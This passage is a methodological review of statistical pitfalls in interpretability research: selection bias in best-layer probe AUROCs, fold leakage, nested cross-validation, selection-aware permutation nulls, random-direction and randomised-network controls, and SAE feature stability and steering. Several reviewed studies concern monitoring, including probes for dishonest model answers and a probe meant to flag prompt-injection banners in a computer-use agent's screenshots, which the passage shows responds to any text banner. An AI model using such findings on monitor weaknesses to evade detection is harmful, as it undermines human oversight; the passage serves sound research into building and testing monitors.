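The bottom row describes a researcher who treats each SAE feature as a probe and keeps the best one. With 20 documents per class, the AUROC of a useless feature has a standard deviation of 0.092. Under a normal approximation, the highest of 65,536 independent values is on average about 4.3 standard deviations above 0.5, or about 0.90. This is slightly too high because the approximation is less accurate so far from the centre, and the exact distribution of ranks gives about 0.87.

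This assumes that every feature fires in every document. A feature that fires in only 9 of the 40 documents cannot have an AUROC above 0.725, even if all nine are outputs, so the best score among real SAE features will usually be lower. Correlation between candidates also reduces the inflation, because neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores and similar penalties rank the documents in nearly the same order. But combining 30 layers, three token positions and five penalties still gives 450 candidates.

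Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, provide data on the effect of choosing a layer. They trained probes on four language models to tell correct answers to medical exam questions from incorrect ones. They used a language model to rewrite 500 questions and answers in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. For each model and style, the reported AUROC comes from the layer that did best on the same test set.

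As a check, Mishra and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels. These had an average AUROC of 0.488 across all layers, which they describe as close to chance. But the reported results are best-layer scores, so they should be compared with best-layer scores on shuffled labels. Those 16 scores average 0.557, and the highest is 0.622. The average is close to the 0.57 expected from the best of 15 useless and independent layers on a test set of this size.

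With real labels, the textbook scores of 0.73 to 0.80 are far above anything that choosing a layer alone could produce. The results on clinical notes are less clear, because the two smallest models scored 0.607 and 0.613, below the highest score with shuffled labels.

The choice of layer also affects the study's main comparison. Moving from textbook style to another style lowered the AUROC by 0.095 on average when each style had its own best layer, and by 0.160 when Mishra and colleagues chose the layer on textbook questions alone. Moving to a different collection of exam questions, with the layer fixed in advance, lowered it by 0.21. They conclude that a change of dataset lowers the AUROC about twice as much as a change of style. With the layer fixed in both cases, the ratio is about 1.3.

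### Leakage

Cross-validation is a fair test only if every step that uses the labels excludes the held-out fold. A common mistake is to choose the features using all 80 documents and then cross-validate a probe on those features, which lets the held-out documents influence the choice of features.

Suppose all 65,536 features are independent noise, and the researcher keeps the ten with the largest difference in mean. Each will differ between the datasets by about 0.9 standard deviations. Because the researcher selected the features using all the documents, this chance difference also appears in the held-out folds. A probe that adds up the ten features separates the two classes by about 0.9 × √10 = 2.8 standard deviations, which gives a cross-validated AUROC of 0.98. With the best 100 features, it would be almost 1. If the researcher selects the features again in each training fold, the AUROC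 is about 0.5.

Related documents can also leak information between the training and held-out folds. If five outputs answer the same prompt and are split across the folds, the probe can learn features of the prompt instead of the difference between the datasets. This usually raises the held-out score, but it can also lower it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) trained probes on pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often separated the pairs, so the probe was tested on near copies of training examples for which it had learned the opposite label. At one layer, held-out accuracy was 24%, well below chance. It was 56% when each pair was kept in the same fold.

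### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation separates the documents used to choose a probe from those used to score it. For the running example, the steps are:

1. Divide the 80 documents into five outer folds, each with 8 outputs and 8 references. Keep documents from the same prompt in the same fold.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. On the other 64 documents, cross-validate every combination of layer, token position, number of features and penalty. Choose the features again in each inner training fold.
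4. Train a probe with the best combination on all 64 documents, and compute its AUROC on the 16 documents set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four folds and average the five AUROCs.

The average estimates how well the whole procedure works when it has 64 documents to learn from. If the five rounds choose different layers, that is worth reporting, because it means no layer is clearly best on these data. To get a single probe for later use, the researcher runs step 3 on all 80 documents and trains on all of them. If the researcher sees a disappointing result, adds new candidates and runs everything again, the selection bias returns.

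The result also depends on how the documents are divided into folds. Repeating the procedure with many random divisions and averaging the results removes most of this variation. However, the spread between repetitions is not a standard error, because every repetition uses the same 80 documents. A thousand repetitions can make the average stable without bringing it closer to the AUROC on new documents.

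Leaving out one document at a time lets the probe train on the other 79, but pooling the 80 resulting scores into one AUROC can badly bias the result. For example, a probe that has learned nothing might score each held-out document by the share of outputs in the training set. That share is 39/79 (0.494) when the held-out document is an output and 40/79 (0.506) when it is a reference. Every reference then scores above every output, and the AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Real probes show a weaker version of this effect.

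One solution is to leave out one output and one reference together, train a probe on the other 78 documents and record which of the two scores higher, so that both scores come from the same probe. The AUROC is the share of the 1,600 pairs in which the output scores higher. Computing the AUROC within each balanced fold, as in the steps above, also works and needs far fewer probes.

### A null that repeats the selection

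A selection-aware null shows how high the best AUROC would be by chance alone. It is a permutation test that repeats the choice of layer and features after every shuffle and records the best AUROC each time. The real result has to exceed the 95th percentile of these scores.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used this method on samples about the size of the running example. Bielik is a family of Polish language models, and the study covers four of them with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It tests whether a model's activations, before it starts to answer a question about a name, show that it has never encountered that name. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka compiled 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones, and asked the models a question such as "Who is …?" about each name.

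Two of the scores need no training. They measure whether a few neurons in a layer account for most of the activity. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

and the scores are Σ pᵢ² and the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The third score comes from a logistic-regression probe with five-fold cross-validation. Brzezinka reports the best layer for each model, and for the untrained scores also the better of the two.

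| Famous against invented athletes | Untrained scores | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Layer chosen on half the names, AUROC on the other half | 0.93–0.97 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Selection-aware floor | 0.70–0.72 | 0.72–0.74 |

Results for all four groups of names were between 0.95 and 1.00. For athletes, none of the 10,000 shuffles for the untrained scores or the 1,000 for the probe matched the observed AUROC. The middle row, an average over 200 random splits of the names into halves, estimates the AUROC on new names more realistically because the layer was chosen and scored on different documents.

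A single shuffle would have been a poor substitute for the selection-aware null. It gave values between 0.62 and 0.64, below the null's average of about 0.65, so using it as a threshold would produce false positives in roughly half of all analyses with no real signal.

Brzezinka reports the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, so an AUROC of 0.4 would appear as 0.6. This raises the average reported value under the null above 0.5, even if no layer is selected. The average is 0.55 with 42 names per class and would be 0.61 with 10. Reversing the score is reasonable for an untrained measure if nobody knows in advance which group should have higher values, as long as the same rule is applied to each shuffle. A trained probe already has a direction, so an AUROC of 0.35 on held-out documents means that it failed, and reporting 0.65 would be misleading.

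The floor only accounts for choices that the shuffles repeat. Before computing the untrained scores, Brzezinka cut off extreme activations at the 99th percentile. In a check on the smallest model, this cutoff gave an entropy AUROC of 0.944, and three other settings gave 0.890 to 0.910. The shuffles did not vary the cutoff. An effect of 0.03 to 0.05 does not change the conclusion when the result is 0.2 above the floor, but it could if the result were closer to the floor.

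A result above the floor can also have a trivial cause. The number of tokens in a name alone separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of up to 0.68. This exceeds the threshold of about 0.62 for a single score fixed in advance, so the difference in length is probably real, but it is much too small to explain an AUROC of 0.95. When real but obscure athletes replaced the invented ones, the untrained scores still separated them from famous athletes at 0.97 to 1.00. The untrained scores also separated obscure from invented athletes, at 0.70 to 0.82, so the activations may reflect something about invented names besides their unfamiliarity.

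Probes trained on one group of names mostly worked on the others, with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. The lowest AUROCs, down to 0.64, involved cities, whose questions began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, a probe trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities. A probe trained on cities still scored only 0.82 to 0.98 on writers, so wording was not the only cause of the weaker results.

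### Weak results on answer correctness

The activations were much less informative about whether a model would answer correctly. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of the 42 famous athletes, had a language model check the answers, and tried to predict which athletes the models made mistakes about. Eight of the 12 combinations of model and strictness had at least eight athletes in each group.

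The results were inconsistent. For the smallest model, with 23 athletes in one group and 19 in the other, the probe's AUROC was 0.58, lower than the 0.68 it got with shuffled labels. The best result, which Brzezinka calls suggestive, was 0.93 for the largest model, with groups of 9 and 33. The floor of 0.74 for this model came from a single shuffle of the labels and is too low. In the comparison of famous and invented names, the model's selection-aware floor was about 3.6 standard deviations above 0.5. With groups of 9 and 33, the same distance gives a floor of roughly 0.90. The result of 0.93 is at best slightly above that floor, and one such result among eight would not be surprising even if the activations contained no information about correctness.

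A method that samples five answers and measures how much their meanings vary reached 0.78 to 0.87 at predicting errors. Brzezinka concludes that it succeeds where the activation scores fail, but its figures are not directly comparable with theirs. They cover all 126 athletes, including 84 obscure and invented ones about whom a model will nearly always be wrong, so predicting errors is partly the easier task of recognising familiar names.

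### When random directions also score well

Shuffling the labels tests whether the two groups differ in any way that the analysis can detect. This is not enough to show that a probe detects a particular property. Yen's study shows how different these two questions can be.

Yen changed a year in each biography, then asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to split the biographies into individual claims and correct errors. The model sometimes copied the altered year and sometimes replaced it with the true one from memory. Yen wanted to know whether this resembles a better-known conflict, in which a model answers a question from a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. If so, a probe trained only on the better-known conflict should also detect this one.

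The probe separated 108 claims with the true year from 62 with the altered year, with an AUROC of 0.98 at its best layer. In a second comparison, the maximum AUROC across layers was 0.94 for separating 67 claims that contradicted the biography from claims that the biography supported. A permutation test that accounted for the choice of layer gave p = 0.0005 for both comparisons, the lowest value possible with 2,000 shuffles.

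Yen then replaced the probe with 1,000 random directions. At the layer where the probe scored 0.98, the middle 95% of the random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. If the labels were random, a fixed direction would stay between 0.41 and 0.59 for groups of this size. The observed range is wider because the real groups of claims are far from identical. When two groups differ strongly along the directions in which activations vary most, almost any direction picks up part of the difference. Probes trained directly on the claims had AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 at every layer, even when the task was only to tell one version of the biographies from another. The low p-value therefore shows that the groups have different activations, but not that the probe detects a conflict with memory.

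After a Holm correction for 21 layers, only the last layer beat the random directions, and this depended on how Yen drew them. If the directions were equally likely to point anywhere, or followed the variation in the probe's training data, the corrected p-values were between 0.01 and 0.03. If they followed the variation in the claims themselves, they were 0.15 and 0.19. (The abstract gives one favourable family out of two, while the body of the paper reports two out of three.)

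The high scores also depended on choosing the layer after seeing the results. Yen's original rule picked the layer with the best held-out accuracy on the training task. This was layer 20, where the AUROC for the two groups of years was only 0.63. Yen recommends that studies with small samples report the scores for every layer, a closely matched comparison, the scores of null probes, and a probe trained directly on the target data. The same advice applies when a researcher finds that a ready-made probe, such as one for deception, separates 40 outputs from 40 references. If many random directions also separate them, the result is only weak evidence about deception.

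### Training with one to ten positives

Positive examples are sometimes scarce while negative ones are plentiful, as when a model rarely misbehaves. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), from the research organisation FAR AI, tested whether adding negatives helps. They compared probes trained with many negatives to probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and tested every probe on a balanced set of held-out examples. The probes were trained to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 negatives, and dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 negatives.

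With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. They also raised the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

A simple model explains this pattern. Suppose a probe uses the difference between the two class means, and the activations vary independently with variance 1 along d directions. With n positives and m negatives, the estimated difference has a variance along each direction of

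1/n + 1/m

For three of each, this is 0.67. With three positives and unlimited negatives, it is 0.33, the same as with six of each. The extra negatives are therefore worth at most a doubling of the balanced sample. If the true means are a distance δ apart, the probe separates new documents by about

δ² / √(δ² + d(1/n + 1/m))

standard deviations. For δ = 4 and d = 100, adding 1,750 negatives to three positives raises the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.95. With 100 positives, it is above 0.99 either way. The values of δ and d are only illustrative, but the gain is close to what Tyagi and Heimersheim measured. In the running example, collecting more references would help in the same way, as long as they are comparable to the first 40.

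They also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance declined when they generated 10 or 20 times as many, possibly because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to one another.

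Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their probes' settings in advance for the main results, because three positives are too few to set any aside for validation. But their averages cover the five types of probe with the highest AUROC, which they could identify only with a large test set. The tasks may also be easier than real monitoring. Spam is a simple concept, and they kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. The extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 on text messages, a kind of spam that was not in the training data, and lowered the share of positives caught by 3.1 points. A researcher with only three positives could train such a probe but could not measure its accuracy with any precision.

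Changing the model's input text can also get more from a few examples. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that adding a prompt about the task before collecting the activations made probes considerably more accurate in moderation, question answering and sentiment classification.

### SAE features or raw activations

SAE features may help when samples are small. If one feature already corresponds to the concept, a probe only has to select that feature instead of learning a direction in thousands of dimensions. But encoding loses some of the information in the activations, and there may be no feature for the concept.

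Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with classifiers trained on raw activations on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they used only the training examples to choose the 16 or 128 features whose means differed most between the classes, then fitted a logistic regression to those features. They trained five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024. In separate tests, they made one class rarer or gave some training examples the wrong label.

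For each task, they picked the method with the highest validation AUROC, as a researcher would, rather than using test scores to find the best SAE probe and the best alternative. They did this once with only the standard classifiers and once with SAE probes added, then compared the test results. In the tests with wrong labels, where validation scores are unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any training size. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the highest validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. When data were scarce or one class was rare, this happened on up to 40 tasks, still without an average gain. When validation scores are noisy, each added method is another chance to select one that isn't the best on the test set.

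An earlier version of the work was more positive about SAE probes. On about 60 tasks, they beat the alternatives 27% of the time overall and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. The researchers chose the SAE that won most often on the test data, though they also selected among the standard classifiers by test score. In the later paper, Kantamneni and colleagues warn that trying many SAEs and keeping the one with the best test AUROC can make SAE probes look better than they are.

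SAE probes also did worse when the test data differed from the training data, for example when a phrase appeared in another language. This evidence is more limited because Kantamneni and colleagues used eight such datasets. Logistic regression on raw activations is therefore a sensible default for a researcher who only wants to separate outputs from references, even with few examples.

SAE features are easier to interpret, which can help the researcher find out what a probe has learned. In the earlier tests, one feature separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of about 0.80. The feature detected whether a text ended with a full stop, and more of the ChatGPT samples did.

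## What a real difference says about the model

Suppose the example feature also fires more often in model outputs on new documents, and a language model has labelled it "admits a mistake". The researcher can now say that the two sets of texts differ. But this doesn't show that the outputs admit mistakes more often, because the feature may respond only to the word "sorry". It also doesn't show that the feature influences what the model writes.

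### Four claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The texts differ | A significant difference between comparable datasets, ideally repeated on new documents |
| The model represents the difference | A clearer difference than an untrained network would show on the same texts |
| The feature means what its label says | Firing when the concept appears without its usual words, and silence when the words appear without the concept |
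| The feature drives behaviour | A change in behaviour when the researcher changes the feature, and a smaller one after a comparable change to something else |

Each claim can be true without the ones below it, and some can be true without the ones above them. For example, a feature for the word "wait" may be wrongly labelled "reconsiders an answer". If a researcher strengthens the feature, the model may still write "wait" more often, which would show that the feature affects behaviour. A feature can also detect a concept accurately without affecting which word the model writes next.

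If a separate reader model processed the texts, evidence about representation and behaviour applies to that model, not to the chatbot that wrote them.

### When a few words are enough

Matching length and topic removes some surface cues, but many behaviours have their own vocabulary. A model's step-by-step reasoning contains "wait", "let" and "therefore" more often than ordinary prose does, so a feature that responds to any of these words can pass a test for reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, measured how common this is.

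Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each of two reasoning datasets and 1,000 from a general collection, and cut them to 64 tokens. They took each feature's maximum activation in each text and ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation. The top 100 features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset, so they distinguished the two kinds of text. For each feature, they then found the words and short phrases on which it fired most strongly and inserted a few into the non-reasoning texts. In the 14 combinations in the main results, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

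That range includes weak effects. A feature counts if d is at least 0.2 with whichever method of insertion worked best. If a feature never fires in the unaltered texts and fires with equal strength in a share p of the altered ones, then

d = √(2p/(1 − p))

so firing in 2% of the altered texts is enough. A large effect, with d of at least 0.8, requires firing in about 24%. By this stricter standard, inserted words activated 23% to 66% of the features, or 44% on average. That is still a lot of features to mistake for reasoning.

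Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 of the remaining features in each combination, 248 in total. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature responded to and wrote counterexamples of two kinds:

- Text without reasoning that makes the feature fire at more than half its maximum on the reasoning texts. One illustration is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay".
- A paraphrase of a reasoning text that keeps the argument but holds the feature below 5% of that maximum.

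None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The procedure classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as tracking something other than reasoning.

This standard is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. A feature that tracks reasoning in nearly all ordinary text might still fail. To interpret the zero, we would need to know how often the same procedure rejects features whose labels are correct. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and say that information about reasoning may be spread across many features.

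They also give a theoretical reason to expect surface cues. In their simplified model, the activation for a reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a word that all the reasoning texts share. The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It has a length of about 1, spread randomly over k − 1 other directions. An SAE that penalizes the sum of its values with strength λ removes every component smaller than λ/2 and shrinks the others by λ/2.

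Suppose a and b are both 1, λ/2 is 0.2, and there are 100 other directions. The word's component shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared length. The reasoning is spread over the other directions, with components of typically about 0.1 each. Most of these shrink to zero, and together they keep only about 1% of their squared length. Real SAEs are more complicated, but this suggests that the features at the top of a ranking may often be cues like the word, not the reasoning.

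A researcher can try a small version of these tests on the running example by inserting "sorry" into the 36 references where the feature doesn't fire and rewriting the 14 outputs where it fires so that they admit the mistake without that word. If the feature then fires in most of the altered references and few of the rewritten outputs, "the word sorry" is a better label.

### A near-perfect probe and a scrambled banner

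Probes can also learn surface cues, and a high AUROC doesn't rule this out. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious instructions in the screenshots of a computer-use agent, a model that operates websites. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At one step of each task, they added a banner with a malicious instruction to the screenshot.

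A probe trained on 48 tasks and tested on 20 others separated the 20 steps with a banner from about 200 steps without one. Its AUROC was 0.998, with a 95% interval of 0.991 to 1.000 from resampling whole tasks. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.492 on the same test, so overfitting does not explain the result.

Li and colleagues then changed the banner's content but kept its step, position, font and colour. They scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

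| Banner | AUROC against pages without a banner | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.327–0.647) |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.585–0.867) |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.970–1.000) |

The probe responded to gibberish as reliably as to a malicious instruction. With 20 tasks, the interval around the AUROC of 0.489 is too wide to show that the probe gives the two similar scores. But the AUROC of 0.998 is no longer evidence that the probe detects malicious content, because a detector of text banners would do just as well.

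The harmless instructions allow another interpretation. The malicious banner scored higher than the harmless one in 18 of the 20 tasks. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of about 0.0004 if each order were equally likely and the tasks were independent. However, Li and colleagues used only five harmless texts, so the 20 comparisons are not fully independent. The scrambled banners also kept the characters, punctuation and capitalisation of the malicious ones, so the probe may have learned to recognise that typography.

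How closely a control is matched can change the conclusion. Li and colleagues originally planned to use a harmless banner with the same shape but a different colour, length and tone. The probe barely distinguished it from clean pages (AUROC 0.537), which on its own would have suggested that the probe does not respond to harmless banners. For a harmless banner with matched colour, font, position and approximate length, the AUROC was 0.993.

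Li and colleagues also tested attacks hidden in the text of a page or in the output of a tool. The probes for these had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.77. A classifier with only four inputs, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, reached 1.00. They note that this is true by construction, because only the attacked steps contain extra text. In a more informative comparison, with harmless insertions of similar length, the probes' AUROC was about 0.36 for both kinds of attack. The probes tended to give the harmless text the higher score, probably because they had learned to detect added text.

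All these comparisons reuse the original probes. A new probe trained to separate malicious from scrambled banners might succeed. The results therefore show what these probes learned but leave open whether the model represents malicious intent.

### Comparing with an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for multiple tests, it found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on the language model BERT with random weights instead of trained ones.

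The experiment passed 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and averaged the activations over tokens. Some principal components in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

These two results have different causes. The correlations are uncorrected on purpose and, according to the paper, would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests. But the probe has probably found a real difference between the texts. Even a random network gives "wonderful" and "awful" different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with which label. No correction would remove the probe's result, because positive and negative reviews do differ. But the result does not show that the network understands sentiment.

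The paper separates four kinds of error:

- Estimation error comes from limited data, random seeds or missing corrections.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the model poorly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between estimate and claim occurs when, for example, a researcher reports that a probe can read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

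Standard statistical methods, including corrections for multiple tests, address estimation error. Comparing the model with randomised networks exposes many cases where the estimate doesn't support the claim. Neither approach can distinguish between explanations that fit the available data equally well. That requires different data, usually from interventions.

A researcher can use randomised networks as the null hypothesis by randomising the weights B times and repeating the whole analysis on each network. The p-value follows the formula for permutation tests, where b is the number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. This tests whether the model's training made the difference between the texts easier to detect, while shuffling the dataset labels tests whether the texts differ at all.

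*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests with 100 random networks each. With 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the task was to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on the random networks.

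The third test used the small model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the outputs of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones by a small but highly significant amount.

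Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment from its training. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and single words reveal so much about the tone of a review that training may have had little to add. The paper suggests comparing this result with one from a task that a probe cannot solve from the words alone.

For an SAE feature, an easier check is whether simple word counts separate the outputs from the references as well as the feature does. If they do, the researcher can report the difference in wording and doesn't need the SAE to explain it. The base-model control in the 43-feature study of concealment is a narrower test of whether a particular round of training changed how the model represents the text.

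### Random dictionaries

The SAE also needs a control, since the features it learns may not be the ones the language model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on artificial data with known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features each and counted a true feature as recovered if an SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

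When some true features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When every true feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three still recovered almost none.

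Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the SAE has found the right features. In a comparison of two datasets, the loss of rare features matters most, because a rare behaviour may have no feature of its own. A list of differing features can then miss that behaviour even with thousands of documents.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions whose learning they restricted. They trained all of the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features. In one restricted version, the decoder directions stayed at random values. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In a third, the encoder weights stayed random.

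The version with limited movement did nearly as well as a normal SAE. When a language model used descriptions of the features to predict where they fire, it was right 88% of the time with this version and 90% with the normal one. In a test of editing facts inside the model, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, the limited version scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72.

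However, the near-tie is with an SAE that still learned a good deal, because a limit of 0.8 leaves plenty of room to move. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept, but a direction that can move as far as the limit allows can reach about 0.6. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse. They explained 58% and 60% of the variance, against 85% for a normal SAE, and scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing facts.

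Fully random directions matched the normal SAE on one test that resembles a dataset comparison. For concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text, Korznikov and colleagues picked the feature with the largest difference in mean and used it as a classifier. At one sparsity setting, the random directions and the normal SAE both reached 70% accuracy. Among 73,728 random directions, a few will line up with almost any broad concept. Such a feature can separate two datasets, even on new documents, without having a clear meaning. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs.

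*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) reports that a trained SAE outperformed a control dictionary with the same number of features but random weights. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, in a collection of clinical trial plans. For each attribute, Shen picked the best single feature on half the trials and scored it on the other half. The SAE's features detected 58 attributes with an F₁ score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.5, compared with 19 for the random dictionary.

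Shen also trained a probe on each dictionary and had a language model name the features the probe selected. A second model received only the name and had to identify the passages where the feature fired. It succeeded for 46% of the SAE features and 20% of the random ones. When the test included passages with weak firing, the figures fell to 25% and 4%.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Shen's random dictionary was untrained, and it did badly at producing features that a model can name. The corresponding version in Korznikov and colleagues' study had a random encoder, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on the description test. Both studies suggest that classification accuracy is a poor measure of whether features are meaningful. Shen describes the SAE probe as "at least as accurate" as the random one at predicting whether a trial would be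 completed, which is a much weaker result than the SAE's advantage in naming.

Even in Shen's study, the language model named 11,082 features, but only 1,772 (16%) passed the naming test. These results come from one SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so the percentage may differ elsewhere. It is still a good reason to test any feature's label before reporting it.

### Training the SAE again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They matched each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder gave it the same match, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between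 SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduces the share of features without a match. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the values were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap for smaller ReLU SAEs of this kind.

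Features that appeared with more seeds had better descriptions on average, but some that appeared with only one were easy to interpret, so unshared features are not necessarily noise. One single-seed feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description identified the right passages 87% of the time. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

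Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. This is enough for finding differences between texts. If the feature in the running example fires in 14 outputs and 4 references, that count is correct whether or not another SAE would have learned the feature. But the claim that the model has a unit for admitting mistakes is much weaker if a retrained SAE doesn't learn that feature.

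A researcher can check this with a second SAE for the same layer. Features should be matched by direction, or by where they fire in a large separate collection of texts. Searching the second SAE for the feature that best reproduces the pattern in the 80 documents would be an unfair test, because one of 65,536 features may roughly match it by chance.

### From ranking to intervention

To find out whether a feature drives behaviour, researchers change it and observe the output. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activations, and ablation removes the feature's contribution. Guo and colleagues show that ranking features by how much they differ between two datasets can be a poor way to choose which to test first.

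Texts only show how the model responds to activations that occur in them. If two features always fire together, the data cannot show whether the output depends on one or both, but switching one off would. More generally, 80 activation vectors vary along at most 79 directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random steering direction has about 99% of its length outside those 79. Two models could give identical outputs on all 80 documents and respond in opposite ways to steering.

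With access to the model's weights, researchers can estimate the effect of a small intervention from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation. If F(H) is the output for the activations H, and Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes, the estimated effect is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where E is the average over prompts. This takes one backward pass through the model for each prompt. A linear probe can also produce a prediction, by treating its weight for a feature as the effect of changing it. But a probe gives the feature credit for everything that tends to vary with it, whereas an intervention changes that feature alone.

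Guo and colleagues compared the two predictions on four combinations of model and SAE, using prompts with short factual answers such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak". For ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes in 17% to 35%. The probes did worse than chance, probably in part because they read only the last token and so predict no change when a feature fires only on earlier ones. The size of the change predicted by the probe was also typically tens to hundreds of times larger than that predicted by the gradient.

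In the Turkish example, a statistical ranking selected 39 features. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, but features selected by correlations, rank tests or probe weights also had smaller average effects on new prompts than features selected by gradients. A researcher who wants to steer a model should therefore not rely on p-values to choose features.

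### What steering can confirm

A change in behaviour after steering still needs interpretation. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with three of their top-ranked features, each at twice its maximum value on the reasoning texts. They tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
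| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls these changes minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 24 percentage points on GPQA. But the fall is not evidence that feature 1053 represents reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have stopped producing usable answers, which adding a large vector in almost any direction can cause.

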